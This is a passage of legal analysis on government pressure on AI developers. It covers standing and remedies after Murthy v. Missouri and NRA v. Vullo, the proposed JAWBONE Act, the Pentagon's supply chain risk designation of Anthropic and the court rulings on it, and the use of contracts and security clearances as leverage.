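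A company that proved a bad motive might still get no money from the official herself if she had qualified immunity. The Second Circuit granted Vullo that immunity in *NRA v. Vullo* (2025) because the law was unsettled on pressure aimed at the "nonexpressive conduct" of third parties. The NRA (2025) asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. Until a court rules on whether training is speech, an official who stopped a training run could try the same defence, though it should be weaker if she was plainly punishing a critic.

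## Who can sue over informal pressure, and what a court can do

When an official pressures a developer into pausing a training run, there may be nobody both able and willing to sue. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show that she has suffered or will soon suffer an injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it. In June 2024, less than four weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court threw out a much larger jawboning case because the plaintiffs could not show standing.

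### Murthy v. Missouri

Missouri and Louisiana, along with five people whose posts social media companies had removed or restricted, sued dozens of federal officials and agencies in 2022. Three of the five were doctors who had criticised pandemic policy, and one ran a right-wing news site. The fifth, Jill Hines, campaigned against mask and vaccine mandates.

Officials had contacted the platforms often and sometimes angrily. In 2021 White House staff pressed Facebook to do more about false claims about Covid vaccines. That July President Biden said platforms were "killing people", and his communications director said the White House was reviewing whether they should be legally liable for false posts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told platforms which health claims it considered false. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) communicated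 with them about election posts.

On 4 July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, barred much of the administration from urging platforms to remove lawful posts. The Fifth Circuit narrowed his injunction, but Bambauer (2024) points out in *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* that it still covered platforms the plaintiffs did not use and posts on any topic. The Supreme Court suspended the injunction that October and agreed to hear the case.

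On 26 June 2024 six justices ruled that none of the plaintiffs had standing. Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted that the platforms had been removing false claims about Covid since before Biden took office, so they could have removed the plaintiffs' posts under their own policies. The Fifth Circuit had attributed every such decision at least partly to the government. In a passage quoted in ABA Journal's *5th Circuit 'glossed over complexities,' Supreme Court says*, Barrett instead required each plaintiff to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before the platform acted against that plaintiff's posts on it. Hines came closest, but Facebook had acted against one of her groups before the White House made any relevant request.

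The plaintiffs wanted an injunction, which controls what officials do next, so they had to show that officials were likely to get them censored again. Proof of past censorship would not have been enough. By 2022 the White House had largely stopped pressing platforms about Covid. The platforms were free to keep or drop their policies, so an order against the officials might have had no effect.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch. He thought Hines needed to show only that the pressure would predictably lead Facebook to change its policies in a way that affected her. He also thought that a threat could keep working after officials stopped repeating it. On the merits, he considered the pressure coercive, because the president could seek to weaken the platforms' legal protection or bring antitrust cases. In his view, Facebook's anxious replies showed that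 it felt it had to yield. He warned that officials who read the decision alongside *Vullo* would learn that if a coercive campaign "is carried out with enough sophistication, it may get by."

The majority in *Murthy* did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Barrett wrote that without standing the Court had no jurisdiction to consider the question, The Daily Signal reported. An official therefore can't cite the case as permission to press a company in the same way. Bambauer argues that standing and the merits are inseparable in jawboning cases, because a court has to examine how the government affected the plaintiff's speech to decide either. The two overlap, but a threat can be unconstitutional even if the company ignores it, in which case its users have lost nothing and cannot sue.

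### Who could sue over a paused run

If an official threatens to investigate an AI company and the company stops training its next model for six weeks, the company has the best claim to standing. It has lost time and money, it knows what the official said, and its executives can testify that they would otherwise have continued. It doesn't have to defy the official before suing. In *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007), the Supreme Court let a drug company challenge a patent while still paying royalties on it, because the risk of a much worse penalty had effectively coerced the payments.

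The company under pressure may be the least willing to sue. In Rhode Island, the publishers sued while their wholesaler sent back the books. The NRA sued over threats to its insurers, and social media users sued over pressure on Facebook. After the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, a customer sued while Anthropic negotiated. An AI company would hesitate too, because it needs the government's goodwill for contracts and export licences. If it had described the pause as its own decision, the government's lawyers would quote that in court. Anthropic did sue the Pentagon, but only after the Pentagon had punished it and it had less goodwill left to protect.

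An employee might lose a bonus that depended on the launch, or lose her job. That is a real injury, but her employer inflicted it, and the official violated the employer's rights rather than hers. Courts seldom let one person sue over another's rights. Her case would be stronger if the government had acted against her directly. For example, the Commerce Department's letter applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so one of them could have traced her loss of access to the government. Likewise, an official who demanded that a company fire a researcher over an essay would be targeting the researcher's own speech.

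Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June, had lost an existing product, whereas a customer waiting for an unfinished model can't say when it would have been ready or how good it would have been. She might claim a right to receive the model's answers, much as the states in *Murthy* claimed an interest in hearing from their citizens online. The justices rejected the states' claim because the states could not name a speaker or topic they had been unable to follow, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Murthy v. Missouri*. A customer whose contract promised access to the new model by a fixed date could at least show what she had lost.

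Investors lose money if a pause lowers the share price, but the law treats that as the company's loss. A shareholder can ask to sue on the company's behalf, though judges usually leave that decision to the directors. The shareholder may have a better claim against the company if it concealed a threat and told the market it had paused voluntarily. A publicly traded company therefore has a reason to disclose pressure even if it never intends to sue.

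Outside developers build their own products on the company's models. A start-up that had hired engineers to work with the new model could claim their wages as a loss. But it could still use the old model or a rival's, and the official never threatened the start-up. Its claim would be much stronger if she had stopped the training run to punish the start-up for its speech, which is the motive the NRA alleged against Vullo.

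### The company's own safety policy

Any plaintiff other than the company has to prove why the company stopped training. Suppose the company's published safety policy requires it to halt any run if the model passes a test of hacking ability. The model passes on Monday, the official makes her threat on Tuesday, and the company halts the run on Wednesday. The threat may have been decisive, but the policy alone would explain the halt. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* faced the same difficulty because the platforms already had their own rules.

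Suppose the official makes the threat on Monday, the company halts the run on Tuesday, and the model doesn't pass the test until the following week. A customer can argue that the policy did not yet require a halt. The company could answer that its researchers expected the result. A judge might believe that, because AI companies paused some training in 2026 without any known request from officials.

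*Bennett v. Spear* (1997) gives outsiders a better argument. Oregon ranchers feared losing irrigation water because the Fish and Wildlife Service had told another federal agency to keep more of it in two reservoirs to protect endangered fish. Although the other agency would make the final decision, the Supreme Court let the ranchers sue because the advice had a "determinative or coercive effect" on that agency. A customer of an AI company could argue that an official's threat had the same effect on the company. This argument would be strongest when the threat was explicit, since a hint is harder to describe as coercive.

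Outsiders also need evidence. Creeley (2025), the legal director of FIRE, told senators in *Testimony of Will Creeley* that only the government and the platforms know about this kind of pressure, and that neither usually wants to disclose it. The same would be true of a phone call about a training run. The *Murthy* plaintiffs obtained internal emails and had a record of tens of thousands of pages, but they still lost. A paused run would be easier to investigate, because a judge would have to explain one company's decision on one date instead of years of decisions about posts.

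### Injunctions and the end of the Missouri case

What a successful plaintiff can get depends partly on whether the official works for the federal government or for a state.

| Remedy | Federal official | State official |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction against further threats | Possible | Possible |
| Damages from the official for violating the First Amendment | Not available | Available, unless she has qualified immunity |
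| Review under the Administrative Procedure Act | Only of final agency action | Not available, though state law may allow a similar challenge |

An injunction would order the official to stop threatening the company but would not require the company to resume training, so a customer might win and still not get the model. An injunction may also come too late. The *Murthy* plaintiffs waited 14 months for their first one, much longer than a six-week pause would last. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but probably only if the company itself asks and has clear evidence of a threat.

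Courts may also dismiss a case when the official leaves office or the administration changes, a problem that the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* describes. In the Missouri case, though, a change of administration helped the plaintiffs. When the case went back to Judge Doughty after the Supreme Court's decision, Donald Trump, who shared the plaintiffs' view of the Biden administration, was returning to power. The Daily Record's *US settles social media censorship case, bars agencies from threatening penalties* (2026) reports that his administration filed a settlement on 24 March 2026.

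The settlement, a consent decree, bars the Surgeon General's office, the CDC and CISA from threatening Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with a penalty to make them suppress protected speech. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* calls the ban permanent, but Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* says Doughty approved it for ten years. The decree protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the two states' official ones. The agencies can still tell a platform that a post is wrong, as long as they don't attach a threat.

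The decree does not bind the White House, whose staff had pressed Facebook hardest, and it does not cover AI training. The settlement also did not decide whether the original pressure was lawful. But the plaintiffs can enforce the decree against a later administration, as the Louisiana Attorney General emphasised.

### Damages, and what became of *Vullo*

No statute lets people sue federal officials personally for damages over First Amendment violations. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a suit for damages against federal agents personally over an unlawful search, but in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) it refused to allow one over retaliation for speech. A White House adviser who unconstitutionally coerced a company into pausing would therefore not be personally liable to it for damages.

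State officials are more exposed to lawsuits because an 1871 federal law lets people sue them for violating constitutional rights. The NRA used this law to seek damages from Vullo. Its claims against Governor Cuomo and the department Vullo ran had already failed, because states are generally immune from such suits in federal court. Vullo claimed qualified immunity, so the NRA had to show that earlier court decisions had made it clear to every reasonable official that her conduct was unlawful. The Supreme Court left that question to the Second Circuit in 2024.

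In July 2025 the Second Circuit distinguished the earlier cases by whom the official had pressured and what the official wanted stopped. In one, police had pressured a film-maker to take his film off the internet. In another, a village trustee had pressured a chamber of commerce to drop a critic's advertisement from its newspaper. In both, the pressure was meant to stop speech, either by the person pressured or by someone whose words that person published. The judges found no decision from before 2024 that clearly forbade a regulator from pressuring a speaker's business partners over something other than speech, such as insurance. They added that they had misjudged the case themselves in 2022, so they could hardly expect Vullo to have judged it correctly in 2018.

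The NRA cited *Backpage*, in which Sheriff Dart had pressed credit card companies. The judges called it a closer case but distinguished it because Dart had directly stopped people from buying advertisements. The distinction is thin, since processing a payment is no more expressive than writing an insurance policy.

The NRA asked the Supreme Court in October 2025 to decide whether the law had been clear, and whether an obvious violation needs a closely matching precedent. Outside groups filed 12 briefs, according to the Supreme Court docket. On 23 February 2026 the justices refused to take the case, and the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) gives no explanation. The refusal doesn't mean the justices agreed with the Second Circuit, but it left that court's ruling in place and effectively ended the lawsuit, as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case*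 reported. The NRA got no damages from Vullo, despite nearly eight years of litigation and a unanimous victory in 2024.

State officials who act now would find the same defence harder to use, because the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Vullo* covers pressure on business partners. If a state attorney general threatened a cloud provider to make it cut off an AI company whose politics he disliked, the facts would closely resemble those in *Vullo*.

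### Why a telephone call is hard to review

A company without a First Amendment claim would usually argue that the agency exceeded its powers or acted arbitrarily. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the company can generally challenge only a final agency action.

*Bennett* supplies the test for that too. The action must:

- complete the agency's decision-making, instead of being tentative or one step in a longer process
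- determine someone's rights or obligations, or have legal consequences

The advice about the Oregon fish met both conditions. The Fish and Wildlife Service had finished its work, and the other agency could legally harm some of the fish only if it followed the terms in the advice.

A phone call seldom meets either condition. The official may be testing how the company reacts, and her superiors may disagree with her. The company breaks no law if it continues training. Even a formal letter may not be enough. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to review letters from the Food and Drug Administration warning sellers of ear candles that their products were illegal, because the letters sought voluntary compliance and had no legal effect of their own.

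If the official carries out her threat to investigate, the company still may not have a final action to challenge. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that even a formal Federal Trade Commission complaint against an oil company was not final, because it only began the proceedings. The company might wait years for a decision it could challenge, while the pressure to pause would take effect immediately.

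Judges look at an action's effect as well as its form, and in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, one judge treated a social media post as reviewable. The appeals court in Washington has also said, in *Trudeau v. Federal Trade Commission* (2006), that a First Amendment claim brought directly under the Constitution doesn't require a final agency action. The final-action requirement is therefore the biggest obstacle for a company whose only complaint is that the official lacked the power she threatened to use. Such a company can ask a judge to stop an agency that has plainly exceeded its statutory authority, but courts rarely grant these requests.

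### The JAWBONE Act

On 11 June 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression (JAWBONE) Act. It would forbid federal agencies and their employees to coerce, or try to coerce, social media companies, broadcasters or providers of AI systems. Calvert explains that the ban covers pressure intended to add, alter or remove information, programming or generated speech. The Cato Institute notes that the bill has exceptions for lawful investigations and warrants.

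A bipartisan bill would let victims of government censorship threats sue both agencies and individual employees for damages, even if the company had resisted the pressure, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026). People whose posts a platform had removed could sue, as could the platform. States could sue the federal government on behalf of their residents, which the Supreme Court does not normally allow. Agencies would also have to give Congress some of their communications with companies.

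Damages would help plaintiffs like those in *Murthy*, because someone seeking money for a past injury doesn't have to prove that it will happen again. The disclosures could provide some of the missing evidence. But Congress cannot abolish the constitutional standing requirement, so a customer would still have to show that the threat, rather than the company's safety policy, stopped the training run.

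The bill would apply to only some threats over training. An official who stopped a training run because she disliked a chatbot's political answers would probably violate it, since she wanted to change generated speech. An official who feared attacks on hospital computers probably would not, and one who was punishing the chief executive for criticising the White House might not either. An official who threatened an investigation could also claim the bill's exception for lawful investigations, and a court would have to decide whether hers was a pretext.

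Senator Rand Paul's earlier bill went further than the JAWBONE Act, which would allow polite requests. It forbade federal employees even to ask a provider to censor speech, so an official might break the law by politely asking an AI company to remove bomb-making instructions from a chatbot's answers.

LegiScan's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) shows that the Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day he and Wyden introduced it. No vote on it was publicly known by December 2026. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control the committee from that date, so Wyden may be better placed than Cruz to revive it.

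## Government contracts as leverage

An official who cannot order an AI developer to pause training might use the company's government contracts as leverage. Federal agencies spend more than $700 billion a year on contracts, and an agency needs no new law to switch suppliers. The Pentagon used this kind of pressure on Anthropic in early 2026, and by the autumn two federal courts had ruled on the limits of such pressure.

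### What a buyer may do

As a buyer, the government has nearly as much freedom as a private customer. The Supreme Court established this in 1940 in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel*. The Labor Department had set minimum wages for companies that sold steel to the government, and several of them sued, including Lukens, the small producer that later received Kennedy's order for armour plate. The Court rejected the suit because the government may decide whom it buys from and on what terms.

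The Pentagon may choose another supplier, insist on its own terms or let a contract run out. It can usually also end a contract early "for convenience", without accusing the supplier of doing anything wrong. It then pays for the work done so far, but not for the profits the supplier expected later. Congress requires agencies to hold competitions for most contracts, and a company that thinks it lost unfairly can protest, but it can't make an agency buy something the agency doesn't want.

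Banning a company from future contracts is a more serious step. To ban a contractor for misconduct, an agency normally has to give it notice and a chance to reply, and the ban usually lasts no more than three years.

### Contractors who criticise the government

A government has less freedom to drop a supplier when its reason is something the supplier said. The rule began with *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about an Illinois schoolteacher, Marvin Pickering, whose board dismissed him for writing to a local newspaper about the board's spending. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in speaking as a citizen on a public matter against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently. Pickering won because his letter had not disrupted the schools.

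The Court extended this balancing test to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* in 1996, on the same day that it ruled for the towing company in *O'Hare*. Keen Umbehr collected rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. He had to pass the *Mt. Healthy* test for retaliation, and the county could still win if its interest in good service outweighed his interest in speaking.

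If an agency lets a contract lapse because an AI company refused to pause a training run, the company probably has no claim under *Umbehr*, because the agency objected to the company's conduct, not its speech. If the chief executive had also called the request foolish in an interview, the company could sue, but it would have to prove that the interview was a substantial reason for the agency's decision.

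### Conditions that reach outside the contract

Agencies can also attach conditions to their money. In 2003 Congress offered funds to private groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, on the condition that they not spend the money on promoting prostitution and that they adopt a policy opposing it. Some groups feared that such a policy would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help.

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the policy requirement. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may choose which activities to pay for, but may not use its money to control what a group says outside the programme it funds. TPAF (2026), a taxpayers' foundation, cited the decision in a brief supporting Anthropic and argued that the Pentagon had imposed conditions outside the relevant contracts.

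The 2013 rule protects speech, so it doesn't cover every condition on a supplier's other business, though other laws sometimes do. In 1995 President Clinton tried to deny federal contracts to companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down his order because labour law allows employers to hire replacements, and because he was regulating industry rather than acting as a buyer.

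### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the fullest legal test so far of contract pressure on an AI developer. Officials wanted the company to drop limits on what the military could do with Claude, but nobody asked it to stop or slow its training. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's main lawsuit in San Francisco, set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026).

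American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it wanted to put Claude on a new platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to lift most of its restrictions but kept its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. These limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically on the military nor see how the military was using the model.

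From December, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, who later warned AI companies about export controls. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both sides also made their case in public, and Amodei did so in a long essay and a newspaper interview.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

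### The two threats

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Congress created it to stop enemies from hiding malicious code or faulty parts in military equipment. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat the same company either as too dangerous to use or as essential to national security. Lin later cited this contradiction as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage.

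It is uncertain whether the Defense Production Act would have worked. Anthropic could have argued that the Act lets the government go ahead of other customers for a product but not demand one that the company doesn't sell. The Pentagon could have replied that the limits were only written terms, so it wanted the same Claude that Anthropic already supplied. No court had to decide, because Hegseth chose the designation instead.

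Another part of the Act might be more useful to an official who wanted a training pause. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and under Commerce Department regulations an allocation order can require a company to refrain from an activity. The president might, for instance, reserve a data centre's chips for military work and leave too few for a training run, but would probably first have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to defence. Anthropic or anyone else affected could also challenge the allocation, because it would be a formal order.

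### The posts of 27 February

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition.

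A little over an hour later Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, this applied even to work unrelated to military contracts, so a company that made boots for the army could no longer use Claude to answer emails from civilian customers.

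Michael wrote a four-page risk memo afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language with a note that they were "very close", and Anthropic received the letter designating it a supply chain risk.

More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the measures while the case continued.

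### Why Anthropic won in California

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the two sides agreed on the main facts. She first found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Officials had not mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers, and they imposed the measures the day after Amodei's statement. In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

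The government answered that contract negotiations are not protected speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin relied on *Vullo* to reject the first argument, since officials there had also attacked a critic through its business relationships. Against the second, she noted that Anthropic had imposed the same limits for two years while officials praised its work and cleared it to handle secrets. The government's lawyers had also said they feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the contract, so accepting the terms would not have protected the company.

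The government also cited Michael's continued negotiations after Amodei's statement as evidence that officials were not punishing Anthropic for speaking. Lin thought officials had been negotiating with the company and punishing it at the same time, and that they would happily have signed a deal after making a public example of it.

Lin then refused to apply the balancing test from *Pickering* and *Umbehr*, which gives the government some leeway when it manages its own workers and suppliers. Trump and Hegseth had gone beyond managing suppliers by barring Anthropic from every agency and telling private companies not to deal with it. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the test does not cover measures beyond keeping or ending a contract. Lin added that the government would have lost under the test anyway, because the measures were too broad for a hypothetical risk of sabotage.

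Anthropic also won under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a legal right. The designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation and its right to compete for federal work, but the government had not shown Anthropic the evidence or asked for a reply. Lin thought a reply would have mattered. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it cannot reach or change a model once the military has installed it. By the summer the government had dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

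Hegseth had also broken the statute he cited, section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin read this as aimed at hidden attacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The secretary must also determine that no less intrusive measure would do, and explain to Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth asserted that there were no alternatives but didn't discuss any. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth used one by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

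Courts can normally review an agency's decision only once it is final, so Lin also had to consider whether Hegseth's post qualified. The government said that nobody should have taken the ban on commercial activity literally, since Hegseth plainly had no power to impose it. Lin held that the ban was final because Hegseth had announced it himself, effective immediately, and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. She called it a close question whether his instruction to designate Anthropic was also final, but did not decide it because the formal designation followed within days.

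Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no part or only temporary steps. The government also kept its ordinary rights as a customer, so the Pentagon could stop using Claude, buy from other AI companies and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

That answers much of what the government's supporters say. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that a company may decline military work but can't expect to be embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why a boot maker should stop using Claude.

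### The second designation

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes on the same day. Challenges to designations under the second, section 4713 of the federal contracting law, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed a separate case there. On 8 April three judges declined to suspend that designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict in order to spare one company a financial loss.

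On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" covered technology |
| Are honest motives a defence? | Yes, in Lin's view | No, in the majority's view |
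| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld, 25 September |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but wrote that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

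Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her reading seems closer to the statute's purpose. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and nearly every supplier designs its product to do some things and not others. But Katsas could point out that Congress wrote "any person" in this law after writing "adversary" in the other one.

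The appeals court majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's decision, and the two rulings are compatible on the statutes because each applied a different one. They are harder to reconcile on motive. Lin found that Hegseth had acted mainly to punish Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeals court rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim against another action he took the same day in the same dispute. This may be partly because Lin was judging a much wider set of measures, including the ban on private business, and an exclusion from military work is easier to justify as a buyer's precaution.

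On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in mid-November. In April, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. Lin has since granted a permanent injunction. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, published after the September ruling, noted no further action in her case.

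For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. Other agencies may still buy from Anthropic, and contractors may use Claude in their other work.

### What the contract was worth

The agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. In February 2026, Anthropic reported run-rate revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) of $14 billion.

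$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7%

Losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic less than three days' revenue a year. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because it expected to lose at least half its business with defence contractors and similar clients. Even a loss of $2 billion would be 14 per cent of its February revenue run rate and 20 times the agreement's yearly value.

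Anthropic produced this estimate for its lawsuit, so it had a reason to estimate high. The government offered no competing figure but pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. By then Lin had suspended the measures, so the growth is weak evidence of what effect they would have had.

The difference can change the outcome of the decision rule. In the earlier invented example, a six-week pause had an expected cost of $400 million. The company would not pause to avoid the certain loss of both years of the Pentagon agreement, worth $200 million. It would pause to avoid a 30 per cent chance of losing $2 billion, which is an expected loss of $600 million.

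Lin struck down the wider ban, which was the only leverage large enough to influence a decision about training, but left the Pentagon free to withhold its own contract. The appeals court in Washington restored part of the ban, so defence contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Nobody has published an estimate of what this costs Anthropic. The loss should be well below that from a ban on all business with those contractors, because most of them also do work for other customers.

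### A contract that forbids large training runs

Instead of threatening to withdraw a contract, an agency could write the pause into one. Suppose the Pentagon offers an AI company a two-year agreement with this invented clause:

> "For the term of this agreement, the supplier shall not begin a training run larger than the limit in Annex B."

The company may refuse to sign. If it does sign, the limit binds it as any other contract term would.

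The clause restricts far more than the work the Pentagon is paying for, because it also stops the company from training models for anyone else. But the 2013 rule on funding conditions would help the company only if training counts as speech, which is doubtful.

Contracting law is a more likely obstacle. An agency may include restrictive terms only to the extent that it needs them or another law authorises them. The Pentagon could reasonably require a supplier to protect its weights from theft, or to get permission before replacing the military's model. It would struggle to show that it needs the supplier to stop training larger models altogether. A rival that wanted to bid without accepting the clause could protest to the Government Accountability Office.

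President Biden met a similar objection in 2021, when he required federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against Covid. Three federal appeals courts thought he had probably exceeded his powers, because Congress had given him authority over purchasing to make it economical and efficient, not to protect public health. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, but withdrew its decision after the requirement ended. A single agency negotiating one contract would have more discretion than a president imposing a rule on a large part of the economy. Still, the Pentagon would do well to tie the clause to its own security.

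If the clause survived, it would give the government a way to check whether the company had paused training, which a telephone request does not. The official could add a right to inspect the company's data centres and records. A company that knowingly took payment while hiding a forbidden run could be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Employees who know about the run could sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, which gives them a reason to report it.

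Price would be the main obstacle. No leading developer would give up its next model for $100 million a year, so the Pentagon would have to offer several times as much and explain to Congress why it was paying an American company not to train one.

### A company that refuses in silence

Suppose an official privately asks a company to pause training, the company refuses, and neither tells the press. The Pentagon then imposes the same measures on the company that it imposed on Anthropic.

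| Claim | Anthropic's result | The silent company's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech | Won in California, lost in Washington | Poor, unless it gave its reasons privately |
| No notice or chance to reply | Won in California, lost in Washington | About the same as Anthropic's |
| Designation under section 3252 | Won | Good |
| Designation under section 4713 | Lost | Uncertain |
| Ban on all business with defence contractors | Won | Good |

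The company has published no criticism, so it can't use the evidence that persuaded Lin. It might instead rely on what it told the official. In *Givhan v. Western Line* (1979), the Supreme Court protected a teacher who had complained to her principal in private, and Lin counted both Anthropic's private and public explanations as speech. An email arguing that a pause would only help less careful rivals might therefore be protected. A one-word refusal would be much harder to defend as speech, and the government could more easily prove that it was reacting to the refusal to pause rather than to speech.

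This gives a developer that expects punishment an odd incentive to object publicly first. Objecting puts it in a safer legal position, but may also provoke the official and end any chance of a quiet compromise. Judges may be suspicious of a statement that looks designed for a lawsuit, but they can't ignore the fact that officials cited it in their reasons for a sanction, as Michael did.

The silent company would still have its other claims, which do not depend on whether it spoke. Neither continuing to train a model nor limiting how customers use it makes a developer a foreign saboteur, so section 3252 should not apply. The government admitted that the ban on private business had no legal basis.

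The outcome under Section 4713 is harder to predict. The court majority in Washington was concerned about a supplier that stops its product from doing what the military needs, and a company that refuses to pause isn't doing that. If anything, the ruling helps officials who want looser limits more than officials who want restraint. But the Pentagon could argue that a company that trains ever larger models without securing them leaves its product open to tampering by thieves or hostile governments. If the company's security was that poor, this argument would be stronger than the one that succeeded against Anthropic, because it concerns the hidden sabotage that Congress had in mind.

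## Security clearances as leverage

A company needs a security clearance as well as a contract to do classified work for the government. An official who suspends the clearance can stop that work in a day without cancelling the contract, and courts are unusually reluctant to question the decision. In 2025 President Trump suspended or revoked clearances at several law firms and a cybersecurity company, and took one from a lawyer who had represented a whistleblower. All were connected with people who had investigated, sued or contradicted him.

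### Clearances for people and for companies

A personal clearance lets someone see classified information up to a certain level, usually Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, if her job requires it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, investigates most applicants. It checks their finances, foreign contacts and criminal records and, for the higher levels, interviews people who know them. Officials then weigh the results against 13 published guidelines. Getting a Top Secret clearance can take most of a year. An agency that wants to revoke a clearance normally gives the holder written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal, but it can suspend her access before it investigates.

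A facility clearance covers a whole company, despite its name. A company can get one only if an agency or a contractor that already has a clearance sponsors it for particular work. The Pentagon's investigators then look at who owns the company, whether foreigners could influence it and how it would protect secrets. Its senior manager, the chair of its board and its security officers must hold personal clearances at the same level. An official can therefore put the company's clearance at risk by suspending its chief executive's personal clearance.

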